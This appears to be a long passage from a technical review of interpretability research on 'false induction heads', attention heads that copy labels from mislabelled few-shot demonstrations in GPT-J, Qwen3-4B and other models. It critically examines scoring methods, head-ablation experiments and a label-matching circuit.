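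The two scores can pick out some of the same heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) examined the five heads in Llama-3-8B with the highest ordinary scores, using sequences of words from fixed categories. If words for professions had followed words for furniture, an induction head at a new furniture word should attend to those earlier professions. Such patterns appeared, most clearly in the later layers, but not consistently. This qualitative check of five heads doesn't show how many class-sensitive heads the ordinary score would miss.

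Olsson and colleagues measure copying separately. They convert a head's output into logits, subtract the average, discard the negative values, and calculate the attended token's share of the remaining increase. The score ranges from −1 when the head raises only other tokens' logits to 1 when it raises only the attended token's.

Heads that score high on both measures can have different roles. The forum post *some common confusion about induction heads* describes two "name movers" and two "induction heads" in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to decide which of two people a sentence should name next. All four are in the top 10% on both scores, although the two types have different jobs. In a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers call a similar measure of literal copying a "proxy metric" for finding induction heads. The same caution applies to the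 score for false induction heads, which identifies candidates by one attention pattern on one kind of prompt.

### Where the high-scoring heads are

Halawi and colleagues added up the prefix-matching scores of all heads in each layer of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. In all three models the totals are low in the early layers and rise around the critical layers. The researchers call this correlational support for their hypothesis.

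The correlation could plausibly arise even if the heads cause no errors, because high scores and a growing accuracy gap may appear at similar depths simply by depending on the same earlier processing. A head can match "beet" with "tomato" only after earlier layers have represented both as vegetables, so class-matching heads must come fairly late, whether or not they affect the answer. The accuracy gap can't appear much earlier, because until the model represents "beet" as a vegetable, it will do no better than chance with either set of labels.

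The late position of false induction heads may not need the explanation Halawi and colleagues gave, that only late layers represent whether a demonstration is correct. Gao and Gao gave Qwen3-4B sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for one class and "bar" for the other, and also found class-matching heads in the upper layers. Invented labels have no prior meaning that could make them incorrect, so the late position of these heads doesn't depend on detecting falsehood.

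Depth also may not clearly distinguish false induction heads from ordinary ones. In the largest models that Olsson and colleagues studied, most induction heads are in the first half of the network. But their paper also includes a replication by Tom Lieberum, who found induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo mostly from the middle layers onward. One of his examples is in layer 21 of GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, so the two kinds of head may overlap in depth, at least in that model.

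A rise in a layer's total score doesn't by itself show that a few heads do most of the matching, because a total of 1 could come from two heads scoring 0.5 each or from ten scoring 0.1 each.

### Whether the heads promote false labels

A head can attend to the right label without making the model more likely to output it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found this in small transformers trained to copy labels. When the researchers forced each induction head to attend to exactly the right place, most heads became more accurate but remained far from perfect, so part of the error came from the copying itself.

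In larger models too, most heads that score high on prefix matching do not score high on copying. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counted a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an induction head only if it was in the top 5% for both. About 51 of the model's 1,024 heads pass each threshold, but only 7 pass both. Gao and Gao found about two dozen "brake" heads in Qwen3-4B that lower the probability of the most recently seen label. Selecting heads by attention could therefore pick heads that have little effect on the answer, or even heads that lower the probability of the label being copied.

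Halawi and colleagues tested for this by passing each head's output through the logit lens, which gives the head's effect on the logit of every token. The *false label promoting score* is then

logit increase of the permuted label − logit increase of the correct label.

For "beet", this is the increase for "sport" minus the increase for "plant/vegetable". A score of zero means that the head favours neither label.

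The researchers selected the five heads in GPT-J with the highest prefix-matching scores, about 1% of the model's heads. These heads had an average false label promoting score of 6.5. The average for 100 sets of five random heads was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The selected heads therefore scored about 16 standard deviations above the random ones, a difference too large to plausibly attribute to chance. The selection method did not guarantee this result, because the prefix-matching score uses only attention weights and not the heads' outputs.

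The figure of 6.5 is an average, so one or two of the five heads could contribute much less than the rest. Random heads are also an easy comparison, since most would not be expected to favour either label. Gao and Gao drew their random heads from the same layers as the tested heads. Comparing the tested heads with heads that attend to labels regardless of class would be even more informative, because it would show whether promoting the false label depends on class sensitivity.

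### How to read a score of 6.5

The logit difference of 6.5 overstates the five heads' effect on the model's answer. Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output alone, and the lens includes layer normalisation, which rescales any vector to a standard size. When the model runs, the normalisation applies to the whole residual stream, to which every other head and MLP has also contributed. If a head's output were 3% as large as the stream, its direct effect would be roughly 0.03 × 6.5, or about 0.2. That would multiply the odds of "sport" against "plant/vegetable" by about 1.2, whereas a logit difference of 6.5 would multiply them by about 665.

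The score thus shows the direction of a head's effect much better than its size. Gao and Gao avoided this problem by dividing each component's contribution by the size of the complete stream, so that the contributions add up to the model's actual preference between the labels. On that scale, no single head in Qwen3-4B contributed more than 0.2 nats. This figure comes from a different model and different prompts, so it doesn't give the strength of GPT-J's heads, but it shows how much the two measures can differ.

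The test also measures only the direct path from a head to the output. In Qwen3-4B, the class-matching heads gather the labels but contribute little to the answer directly. Other heads in the last six layers turn this information into logits. If GPT-J has similar heads, some could contribute substantially to false answers but score close to zero on label promotion. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a head promotes the false label than a low score is that it plays no part.

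### Whether the heads are specific to falsehood

The prefix-matching score depends on the classes of the inputs and the positions of the labels, but not on whether the labels are correct. If the vegetable lines in the prompt ended in the correct label, "plant/vegetable", a head that matches "beet" with "tomato" could attend to those labels just as strongly and would then get the same score.

The false label promoting score can't distinguish a head that specialises in errors from one that copies any label it attends to, even though it compares a false label with a correct one. On permuted prompts, the label that follows inputs of the query's class is always false, so both kinds of head would pass. Telling them apart would require measuring whether the same heads attend to the true labels on correct prompts and promote them equally well. Removing the five heads reduces GPT-J's accuracy on correct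 prompts only slightly, but this doesn't show that they specialise in errors, because the model may be able to classify a vegetable correctly without the copied label.

Later work makes it more likely that false induction heads may also copy labels when the labels are true. The class-matching heads in Qwen3-4B meet the same attention criterion as false induction heads, but Gao and Gao found them on prompts where following the demonstrations is correct. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied related heads that help a model with a cipher and with addition in base 8, and cautioned that zeroing false induction heads to make a model more truthful could also damage useful abilities. "False" is therefore best understood as a description of the labels in the prompt.

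A separate limitation is that Halawi and colleagues selected the heads and tested label promotion only on Unnatural, a toy task whose inputs are names of familiar objects and whose classes are easy to tell apart. In MRPC, the class depends on whether two sentences mean the same thing, so two demonstrations of the same class may have no subject matter in common. A head that matches beets with tomatoes may not be able to match one pair of paraphrases with another. Removing the five heads also narrows the average accuracy gap on the fourteen other datasets, which is good evidence that their influence extends beyond Unnatural. It is weaker evidence that they work in the same way there, because label promotion was not tested on those datasets.

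The definition also sets no threshold for how strongly a head must attend to labels or how sensitive it must be to their class, so the number of false induction heads found in a model depends partly on the cutoff researchers choose. Halawi and colleagues took the five top-ranked heads. Gao and Gao counted upper-layer heads that attend more to labels of the query's class than to other labels, and found about ninety among the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-4B. Some of these put only a few hundredths of their attention on labels of the query's class.

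## What happens when the heads are removed

The five heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in GPT-J attend to false labels, and their outputs favour those labels when decoded with the logit lens. Halawi and colleagues removed these heads to test whether the model's answers depend on them. Removing them closed more than a third of the accuracy gap on average, while removing five random heads hardly changed it. The benefit was large on a dataset of film reviews but close to zero on some other tasks.

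### The five-head experiment

The researchers set the output of the five heads (of GPT-J's 448) to zero and ran the model on the fourteen text-classification datasets with correct and with false demonstrations. They then repeated the test with five randomly chosen heads set to zero instead.

Zeroing the heads in the permuted prompt about beets stops them from adding anything to the residual stream at the last colon. If the model had relied on them to copy "sport", "plant/vegetable" should become more likely relative to "sport". If the model can also recognise a vegetable without copying, its answer to the correctly labelled version of the prompt should barely change.

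The results broadly match this prediction. With permuted labels, removing the five heads reduced the accuracy gap by an average of 38.3% or 38.9%, depending on the version of the paper. Accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Removing the random heads reduced the gap by only about 4% when the results for the individual datasets are averaged.

The main strength of this test is that Halawi and colleagues chose the heads using only the toy task Unnatural, so they could not have picked heads that happened to look harmful on the fourteen datasets. The toy task also differs greatly from those datasets in its inputs, labels and prompt formats. Removing a head that mattered only for lists of familiar objects would have had little effect on film reviews.

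### Results on individual datasets

The next table covers twelve of the datasets, ordered by the size of the gap before removal. A negative percentage means the gap grew.

| Dataset | Gap before removal, in points | Closed by removing the five selected heads | Closed by removing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 53.1 | 55% | −8% |
| Financial news | 40.2 | 33% | 6% |
| Ethos (hate speech) | 40.2 | 21% | 6% |
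| SICK (entailment) | 36.6 | 15% | −3% |
| DBpedia (topics) | 35.5 | 22% | −1% |
| TREC (types of question) | 34.1 | 18% | 7% |
| Lines of poetry | 28.5 | 31% | 5% |
| AGNews (topics) | 23.5 | 32% | −11% |
| Tweets about feminism | 20.5 | 35% | 6% |
| Medical questions | 11.2 | 37% | 10% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 8.2 | 62% | 23% |
| RTE (entailment) | 6.2 | 95% | 5% |

The earlier versions of the paper report a 22% reduction on DBpedia, and the latest reports 32%. With either figure, on all twelve datasets, removing the selected heads closed more of the gap than removing the random ones.

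The percentages somewhat overstate the effect because the two highest, for RTE and MRPC, come from the two smallest gaps. On RTE, removal closed 5.9 of 6.2 points. With 1,000 prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gap is uncertain by about two points and the percentage by much more. Without RTE and MRPC, the average reduction is about 32%. Averaging the gaps in points, which gives small gaps less weight, also shows a reduction of about a third, from 28 points to roughly 19.

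The gap is the difference between accuracy with correct demonstrations and accuracy with false ones, so it shrinks if the model gets better with false demonstrations or worse with correct ones. A smaller gap is therefore also not necessarily an improvement. For several datasets, the published changes can be used to separate the two effects. All figures below are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Permuted labels, before | Permuted labels, after | Correct labels, before | Correct labels, after |
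|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 33.6 | 68.5 | 86.7 | 92.6 |
| Financial news | 35.2 | 50.7 | 75.4 | 77.7 |
| Lines of poetry | 33.4 | 43.8 | 61.9 | 63.5 |
| SICK | 26.1 | 28.1 | 62.8 | 59.1 |
| TREC | 14.6 | 14.8 | 48.7 | 42.8 |
| MRPC | 49.7 | 49.1 | 57.9 | 52.2 |

As the hypothesis predicts, removing the heads raises accuracy with permuted labels by 10 to 35 points on the three sentiment tasks, without lowering accuracy with correct labels. The clearest case is SST-2, where accuracy with permuted labels rises from well below the 50% expected from guessing to well above it.

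However, the selected heads probably have little to do with the rise from 86.7% to 92.6% on SST-2 with correct labels, since removing the random heads produced nearly the same rise. Something else may have differed between the runs, perhaps the mix of prompt formats, so the random-head runs are a more reliable baseline than the full model. With permuted labels, accuracy is 68.5% without the selected heads and about 35% without the random ones, which still strongly favours the hypothesis.

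On TREC, the gap between accuracy with correct and permuted labels narrows almost entirely because the model does worse on correct prompts. Accuracy with permuted labels rises by 0.2 points, so removing the heads did little to make the model more resistant to false demonstrations. The result on SICK is only slightly better, as accuracy rises by 2 points with permuted labels but falls by nearly 4 with correct ones.

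These losses are unlikely to be noise. Halawi and colleagues report the change in accuracy with correct demonstrations three times, once for each kind of false prompt they compared it with. They removed the same five heads each time, so the three figures should differ only by sampling error. The changes are −5.9, −7.8 and −8.4 points on TREC, and −3.6, −9.4 and −6.2 on SICK. Removing the random heads caused no comparable loss on either dataset.

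Removing the heads therefore hurts accuracy on some tasks more than the average loss of 1.3 points suggests. This also suggests that the heads help on those tasks when the labels are true, which fits the view that they copy labels whether or not the labels are correct. A model that needs the demonstrations to work out the question types in TREC would be expected to lose accuracy without them.

On MRPC, by contrast, the three figures are −5.7, −1.2 and 0.0, so the loss behind the apparent 62% reduction did not recur in the other two comparisons. The five heads most likely make little difference on this dataset. This would not be surprising, since two pairs of paraphrases may have little in common.

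Removing the five heads raised accuracy with permuted labels by roughly 8 points, averaged over all fourteen datasets. Removing every attention head after layer 16 raised it by 10. Most of the improvement can therefore be had by removing only five heads, which is good evidence that the copying in GPT-J is concentrated in a few heads.

### Half-permuted and random labels

Halawi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two milder kinds of false prompt. Removing the heads reduced the gap by an average of about 15% when half of the labels were permuted, and about 31% when all labels were random.

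The heads should do less harm in prompts that mix correct and incorrect labels. Suppose a head attends to the labels of four vegetables, two labeled "sport" and two correctly labeled "plant/vegetable". If it copies all four equally well, it raises the scores of both labels by similar amounts and hardly affects the choice between them. Removing it should then change fewer answers than in prompts where all four labels are "sport".

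But the gaps were also smaller before removal, averaging 12 and 15 points, so the percentages are even less stable than before. With random labels, the reduction was 116% on MRPC and 142% on RTE. A reduction above 100% means the model did better with false demonstrations than with correct ones after removal, which is more likely noise than a real effect. On RTE, removing the random heads widened the gap by 292%. These percentages are consistent with a starting gap of only a point or two, where a change of a few points in either direction would produce a very large percentage.

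Leaving out MRPC and RTE lowers the average reduction in the gap for random labels from 31% to about 15%. Removing the heads widened the gap on three of the fourteen datasets with random labels and on five with half-permuted labels. On tweets about immigration with half-permuted labels, the gap grew by 36% with either set of heads removed. Removal still narrows the gap on average, but the evidence that the heads matter for these milder prompts is weak.

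### The choice of control heads

The comparison with random heads rules out the explanation that removing any five heads would have helped, but not that disturbing the later attention layers in general makes a model less dependent on its prompt. The selected heads have high prefix-matching scores, and heads with such scores are concentrated around and after the critical layer. Five heads drawn at random from the whole model would fall in the first half of the network about as often as in the second. A better control would use random heads from the same layers as the selected ones.

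Halawi and colleagues also describe the control as five random heads, but don't report how the result varies between random draws. They drew 100 random sets when they tested label promotion. Doing the same here would have been useful, because one set of five may contain a head that is important for unrelated reasons. The selected heads' consistent advantage across twelve datasets doesn't rule this out, because a random set that happened to be unhelpful could be unhelpful on all of them.

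Later experiments have varied both the controls and the number of heads removed. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) ranked heads by their ordinary induction score on repeated tokens and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest-scoring. Its random heads came from outside the top 300, so that the control would not include strong induction heads. Removing heads in order of score provides another check, since the effect should weaken as the scores fall. The control still doesn't account for depth, because low-scoring heads may be in different layers from high-scoring ones.

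Heads chosen for a high score on one measure may also score highly on another, a problem that random controls cannot solve. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task shown in the prompt's examples. In twelve transformer models, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. The two kinds of head are distinct, but their scores are correlated, and some function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training.

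A head with a high prefix-matching score might also carry task information. If some of the five heads in GPT-J both copy labels and carry task information, fewer errors after their removal would not show that copying caused the errors. The label-promotion test makes copying a more plausible cause, but it was run only on the Unnatural dataset. A more decisive experiment would block only a head's attention to false labels.

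### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Halawi and colleagues acknowledge a problem with setting a head's output to zero. One can write that output as

o = ō + d,

where ō is the head's average output over many prompts and d is the part specific to the current prompt. For a false induction head, the information that this prompt pairs vegetables with "sport" should be in d. Mean ablation replaces o with ō and so removes only d. Zero ablation also removes ō, which carries no information about the current labels but which later layers may rely on.

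If every prompt in the average paired vegetables with "sport", ō would contain some of the false information, and mean ablation would leave that information in place. Averaging over many different permutations avoids this.

Zeroing the heads may lower a model's overall performance and so hide some of the benefit of removing them. Halawi and colleagues mention this as a reason why removal did not close the whole gap between accuracy with correct demonstrations and accuracy with false ones. But the damage could also exaggerate the benefit. A damaged model tends towards guessing, which is equally accurate with correct and false demonstrations, so damage alone could shrink the gap.

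The results with correct labels help to rule out the second possibility, damage from zeroing, in some cases. On SST-2, GPT-J's accuracy with correct labels rose to 92.6%, whereas a shift towards guessing would have lowered it towards 50%. Its accuracy with permuted labels rose above 50%, which guessing could not have achieved. On TREC, accuracy fell with correct labels and barely changed with permuted ones, so damage from zeroing is a serious alternative explanation there.

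Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages would check this with fairly little compute, and Halawi and colleagues suggest it for future work. The forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports a case in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, in which the two methods identify different heads. This is an informal result about literal induction, which is among the best understood behaviours of attention heads. It is a reason not to rely on only one method, though it doesn't show that the GPT-J result is wrong. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* used both methods.

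Even with a perfect replacement for an early head's output, the results would be ambiguous, because later heads would still receive different inputs and may attend to different positions. Olsson and colleagues therefore also used a pattern-preserving ablation, which removes a head but keeps all attention patterns from the intact model. In a model without MLPs, this is equivalent to subtracting every term that involves the head from the final logits. In the GPT-J experiment, later heads could respond freely. The experiment therefore measures the total effect of removing the five heads, which is what matters for changing a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of that effect comes from the labels those heads copy themselves.

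Olsson and colleagues also observed that removing most attention heads other than induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning. Their measure of in-context learning is a difference, like the accuracy gap, so a change in either of its two terms can change it. The apparent increase is therefore not enough to conclude that most heads are harmful.

### Self-repair

When a head is removed, other parts of the model can compensate for it, an effect known as *self-repair* (McGrath et al., 2023; Rushing and Nanda, 2024). The change after an ablation may therefore understate what the head does when it is present.

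Suppose that the five heads together raise the logit of "sport" by 3 relative to "plant/vegetable". When they are removed, another head that was contributing little starts copying the same label and adds 1, so the advantage of "sport" falls by only 2. An experimenter who looks only at the answers cannot distinguish this from a case where the five heads contributed 2 and no other head compensated.

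Some compensation can occur without any backup head. If removing a head makes the residual stream vector shorter, layer normalisation scales up everything that remains, including contributions from other heads that favour "sport".

Olsson and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an important mechanism in an MLP might draw on two attention heads but work reasonably well with one of them. Testing each head by removing it alone would then make both seem unimportant. Removing heads as a group, as in the GPT-J experiment, reduces this problem, but only for heads within the group.

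A newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, shows signs of compensating for removed heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports removing between one and ten of the model's induction heads in prompts with ten demonstrations. The paper concludes that the model could make up for the loss of some of these heads on tasks with repeated patterns of meaning. On tasks with patterns in the surface form, removing three heads improved performance. The result for patterns of meaning would also occur if the removed heads had never mattered for those patterns. Separating the two explanations would require measuring whether other heads contribute more after the removal than before it.

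Self-repair may therefore explain the part of the gap that remained in GPT-J, which was about 60% by the average of percentages and about two thirds in points. If so, false induction heads matter more than the experiment suggests. A simpler explanation is that other heads also copy labels but fell just outside the top five, an arbitrary cutoff.

Removing more heads could help test both ideas. Halawi and colleagues tried removing 15, 35 and 75 (about a sixth of the model's heads), but they tested these versions only on Unnatural and plotted the results without giving figures. They had chosen the heads using that same task, so the results are little help in estimating how much of the remaining gap removing more heads would close on the other datasets. Zeroing 75 heads is also much more likely to cause general damage than zeroing five.

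The rest of the gap could also come from components that a search for label-copying heads would miss. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* traces influence along particular routes between components and identifies two additional groups of heads involved in handling false demonstrations, which it calls consolidation heads and previous-token heads. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, so it would get a low prefix-matching score even if the copying depended on it.

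### Reviews and replications

ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper for 2024. Its reviewers check the reasoning and presentation but don't normally rerun the experiments. The abstract in the ICLR listing describes false induction heads as a "possible mechanistic cause" of overthinking. This wording is more cautious than the paper's summary of the head experiments, which states that the results "validate our hypothesis". It also fits the evidence better, because the removal experiment covers one model.

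No independent repeat of the five-head experiment appears to have been published for GPT-J or a newer model. The tuned-lens study reproduced overthinking in other models, but that result is about the accuracy of layers and does not show whether particular heads cause the errors. The original paper gives prefix-matching scores for GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX but does not report what happens when their highest-scoring heads are removed. GPT-NeoX would be especially informative to test, since removing all of its late heads together brought no improvement with permuted labels.

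The closest later experiment is in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, which covers Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. The researchers zeroed the 1% and 3% of heads with the highest ordinary prefix-matching scores and compared the results with zeroing equal numbers of random heads. They also tested blocking only the heads' induction attention patterns, leaving the heads in place. If blocking the patterns has the same effect as removing the heads, that effect probably comes from losing the patterns rather than the heads' other functions.

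This design would address several of the objections to the GPT-J experiment, but the study used it to study a different question. It ranked heads by how they respond to repeated random tokens and examined how much they help with few-shot tasks and abstract patterns. A comparable test of false induction heads would rank heads by their attention to labels of the query's class, block only that attention, and measure accuracy separately for correct and permuted demonstrations.

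## How a head matches similar examples and copies their labels

Halawi and colleagues described false induction heads by where they attend and which labels they promote. They chose not to analyse the query, key and value vectors that produce this behaviour, so their account doesn't explain how such a head finds the labels of similar examples. In the permuted prompt about beets, the head attends to "sport" after "tomato" and largely ignores "animal" after "hockey". Its attention scores depend only on the vectors at the last colon and at those labels, and the word "sport" doesn't itself indicate a vegetable. Some earlier component must have recorded that this particular "sport" followed a vegetable.

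General research on in-context learning now explains much of how a head matches similar examples and copies their labels. Most of this research uses arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so applying it to false demonstrations requires some inference.

### Label words collect information about their examples

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that label words gather information about the demonstrations in early layers, and that the final position reads this information from the label words in later layers. They tested the idea in GPT2-XL and GPT-J on four classification datasets, with one demonstration per class.

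A test of the gathering step prevented the label words from attending to any earlier text in five layers at a time. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably. Blocking it in the last five made almost no difference, and neither did blocking it for randomly chosen non-label words.

For the reading step, they added up the attention from the final position to each label across all heads in a layer, and checked how well these totals predict the model's answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the later layers scored close to 0.8. This is only a correlation, and a model that already favours a label might attend to it more for that reason.

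A compression experiment gives stronger evidence that the vectors at the labels contain more than the labels themselves. Wang and colleagues discarded the demonstrations and kept only the internal states at the label words and at formatting words such as "Review:". GPT-J's average accuracy fell from 56.8% to 55.6%. When the model received the same words as plain text, without the stored states, its accuracy was 40.8%. Other words may also hold some of the information. When the researchers kept the states of randomly chosen words in place of the labels, the best of 20 random choices reached 52.3%.

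On the question dataset TREC, GPT2-XL tended to confuse classes whose labels had similar key vectors. When two labels have nearly identical keys, a head will attend to both, so it can contribute to a wrong answer even if it copies perfectly.

### Matching the query with the labels

*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) examines individual heads in Llama-7B and GPT-J. Yu and Ananiadou replaced the labels of five datasets with "foo" and "bar" and gave the models two demonstrations of each class. In each model, they identified six heads that mainly promote "foo" and six that mainly promote "bar".

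Removing the six heads that promote the right answer lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, averaged over both models and both labels. The models switched to the other label, whereas a model that had only lost the ability to match classes would guess and score about 50%. Without its six "foo" heads, Llama-7B almost never got a "foo" query right, but its accuracy on "bar" queries rose from 89.0% to 99.2%. The large drop is therefore better evidence of how strongly these heads promote a particular word than of how well they match the query with similar examples.

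The evidence for matching comes from attention. When Yu and Ananiadou swapped the labels so that "bar" became the right answer, the "foo" heads in Llama-7B attended 22% less to "foo", and the "bar" heads attended 91% more to "bar". In GPT-J, the decrease was 43% and the increase was 86%. They concluded that the query and key matrices measure how similar the new input is to each demonstration, while the value and output matrices extract the label. They also decoded the vectors of one head in GPT2-large at a label "bar" that followed the word "love". The key vector decoded to words such as "kisses" and "charms", and the value vector to words such as "BAR" and "Barron".

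Their prompts, however, always put the two demonstrations of the query's class last, so a head that simply attends more to recent labels would produce the same changes in attention. When the researchers moved those demonstrations to the front, attention to the correct labels fell in both models, so some of the apparent matching by class is an effect of position.

### The circuit in Qwen3-4B

Gao and Gao avoided this problem by comparing pairs of prompts that are identical except for one sentence, one label or the query. They worked mainly with the base version of Qwen3-4B and repeated the central tests in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two other small open models. A prompt in their format might read:

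```
The bread was stale -> bar
What a delightful concert -> foo
The hotel room smelled damp -> bar
We laughed all evening -> foo
Our flight left six hours late ->
```

The right answer is "bar", because the demonstrations pair complaints with "bar". According to Gao and Gao, Qwen3-4B finds it as follows:

1. About twenty *writer* heads in the middle layers attend from each label back to the sentence before it and add the sentence's class to the residual stream at the label. The first "bar" now carries the information that it followed a complaint, which later heads can read as a key.
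2. The same position also holds the identity of the label, "bar", which comes from the token itself. Later heads read this as a value.
3. At the last arrow, other heads write the class of the query into the residual stream. Two heads account for about 40% of this step's effect on the answer.
4. About ninety *reader* heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with the keys, attend to the labels whose keys match, and copy those labels to the last arrow.
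5. The model turns the copied labels into logits, partly through further heads and MLPs in the last six layers.

This mechanism has the same structure as the two-head circuit for literal induction. The writer heads act as the previous-token head by marking "bar" as coming after a complaint, and the reader heads attend to tokens marked this way.

The circuit can only use classes that the model already represents in an accessible form. Qwen3-4B did not learn to sort words by their third letter, however many demonstrations it received, and Gao and Gao found no simple representation of that property at the last arrow. In a similar task, they added a class direction by hand, both at the labels of the query's class and at the query. This raised accuracy from 50% to 71%, but adding the direction in only one of the two places had no effect.

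A missing key of this kind could be why removing the five heads in GPT-J made little difference on the paraphrase dataset MRPC.

### Exchanging labels and exchanging sentences

Two experiments separate the key from the value. Both measure the *margin*, the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations assign to the query's class minus the log-probability of the other label. At a margin of 2 nats, the model gives the first label about seven times the probability of the other.

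In one experiment, Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt without changing the sentences. In the other, they kept the labels but replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class. For example, "The bread was stale -> bar" would become "The bread was delicious -> bar". They then ran the original prompt and patched in only the keys, or only the values, from the altered prompt for the eight most selective reader heads at the label positions.

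| Change to the prompt | Change in margin from the whole edit | From the eight readers' keys | From the eight readers' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | −7.18 nats | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced by one of the other class | −2.87 nats | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Swapping the labels affects the model's output through the values, while changing a sentence affects it through the keys. The eight reader heads account for only part of each effect. When the researchers patched the label positions across all of layers 21 to 29, patching the values reproduced 86% of the effect of swapping the labels, and patching the keys reproduced 2.35 nats of the 2.87-nat effect of changing the sentence.

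Replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the answer depends on the sentence's class and very little on its wording.

The sentence experiment also resembles the situation Halawi and colleagues studied, because it makes one demonstration inconsistent with the rest. The position of "Bar" is now marked as following a compliment, so a complaint query no longer matches it, and a compliment query would retrieve the wrong label.

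The separation of keys and values also appeared in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Changing a sentence had a much smaller effect in Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.23 nats, and the effect acted through the middle layers.

### A formula for attention to matching labels

If the readers are ordinary attention heads that match by class, the softmax function determines how their attention should change with the number of demonstrations. Suppose a prompt has N demonstrations, of which n belong to the query's class. The share of a head's attention that goes to the matching labels is

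m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + c).

L is how much higher the head scores a matching label than a non-matching one. c is the total weight of everything else in the prompt, including the first token, where these heads put attention they do not use.

For example, a hypothetical head might have L = 2 and c = 30. If six of twelve demonstrations match, their labels have a total weight of 6 × 7.39 = 44.3, and the head's attention to them is 44.3 / (44.3 + 6 + 30), or about 0.55. If the twelve demonstrations were divided evenly among three classes, only four would match and the attention would drop to about 0.44.

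Gao and Gao fitted the constants for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations and two to six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B. With the same constants, its median error was 0.07 on prompts with one demonstration per class.

The formula failed on longer prompts. For the invented head above, eighteen demonstrations with nine matches should raise the share from 0.55 to 0.63, but real heads showed much less growth. The median error was 0.15, about twice the limit the researchers had set in advance, and the formula overestimated attention for more than nine heads in ten. One reader gave a total of 0.18 to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine. Each head seems to divide a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, however many there are. Gao and Gao have no explanation for this.

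The failure matters for false demonstrations because GPT-J's accuracy gap tends to keep growing up to 40 demonstrations. If the total attention each GPT-J head puts on labels is also fixed, this growth can't simply come from each head attending more to false labels. More demonstrations might make the classes easier to tell apart or cause other heads to contribute.

### A signal that labels repeat

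Most text contains no demonstrations, so a model that always copied an earlier label after an arrow would often be wrong. Qwen3-4B copies mainly when labels repeat. It retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, between 60% and 80% with two, and 96% with six.

Gao and Gao traced this to a signal that starts with sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9, which attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label. Heads in layers 20 to 23 collect the result at the last arrow, where it is a single direction in the residual stream. This direction mainly lowers the attention scores that the heads reading it give to the first token, which leaves more attention for the matching labels.

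To test the signal, they removed the sixteen heads and added the direction by hand to prompts in which no label repeats. One reader head's attention to the first token fell from 0.91 to 0.37, and the margin rose by 0.58 nats. Only a quarter to a third of the rise depended on the twenty reader heads' queries, so the account of how the signal works is incomplete. The signal is much weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, which still produced a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B.

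The researchers then trained very small transformers on an artificial version of the task. These models developed a repeat signal only when trained on data where copying was useless unless labels repeated. This is a plausible explanation for why larger models have one, because repetition in ordinary text is some evidence that a pattern will continue.

Demonstrations with permuted labels repeat those labels as often as correct demonstrations do, so a signal based on this repetition should enable copying in both cases. The signal is therefore not evidence that the labels are correct.

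### Removing readers and brakes

Gao and Gao tested how much the model depends on the readers. They chose twenty of them using one set of prompts, then replaced those heads' outputs with averages on a new set. The margin fell by 0.74 nats (95% interval 0.55 to 0.95). Doing the same to twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by +0.02 nats. They report an average margin of 0.68 nats for intact prompts with twelve demonstrations, so a loss of this size would leave the model with little preference for the right label.

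No single reader head had much effect, and removing the most important one alone made a difference of only 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao attribute this to the limited strength of each head's output, since individual heads do attend differently to the two classes.

A follow-up test by the researchers shows that this can't be the full explanation. If single readers lacked only strength, amplifying a few of them should make up for the loss of the others. The researchers removed seventeen of the twenty readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on one set of labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced the loss only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. The removed readers evidently contribute information that the remaining three don't.

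The *brakes*, the heads that lower the probability of the most recent label, have a larger effect than the readers. Removing 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for removing 24 random heads. The brakes seem to correct a bias in the readers, which attend more strongly to labels near the end of the prompt. Without the brakes, Qwen3-4B tends to answer with whichever label came last.

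Brakes resemble the *copy suppression* heads that McDougall and colleagues described in GPT-2 in 2023. When other components are about to copy a token from earlier in the text, these heads lower that token's logit.

An experiment that removes many heads together may therefore remove components with opposite effects. This might be part of the reason that removing GPT-NeoX's late heads brought no gain, although Gao and Gao did not study that model.

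### Label words with the wrong meaning

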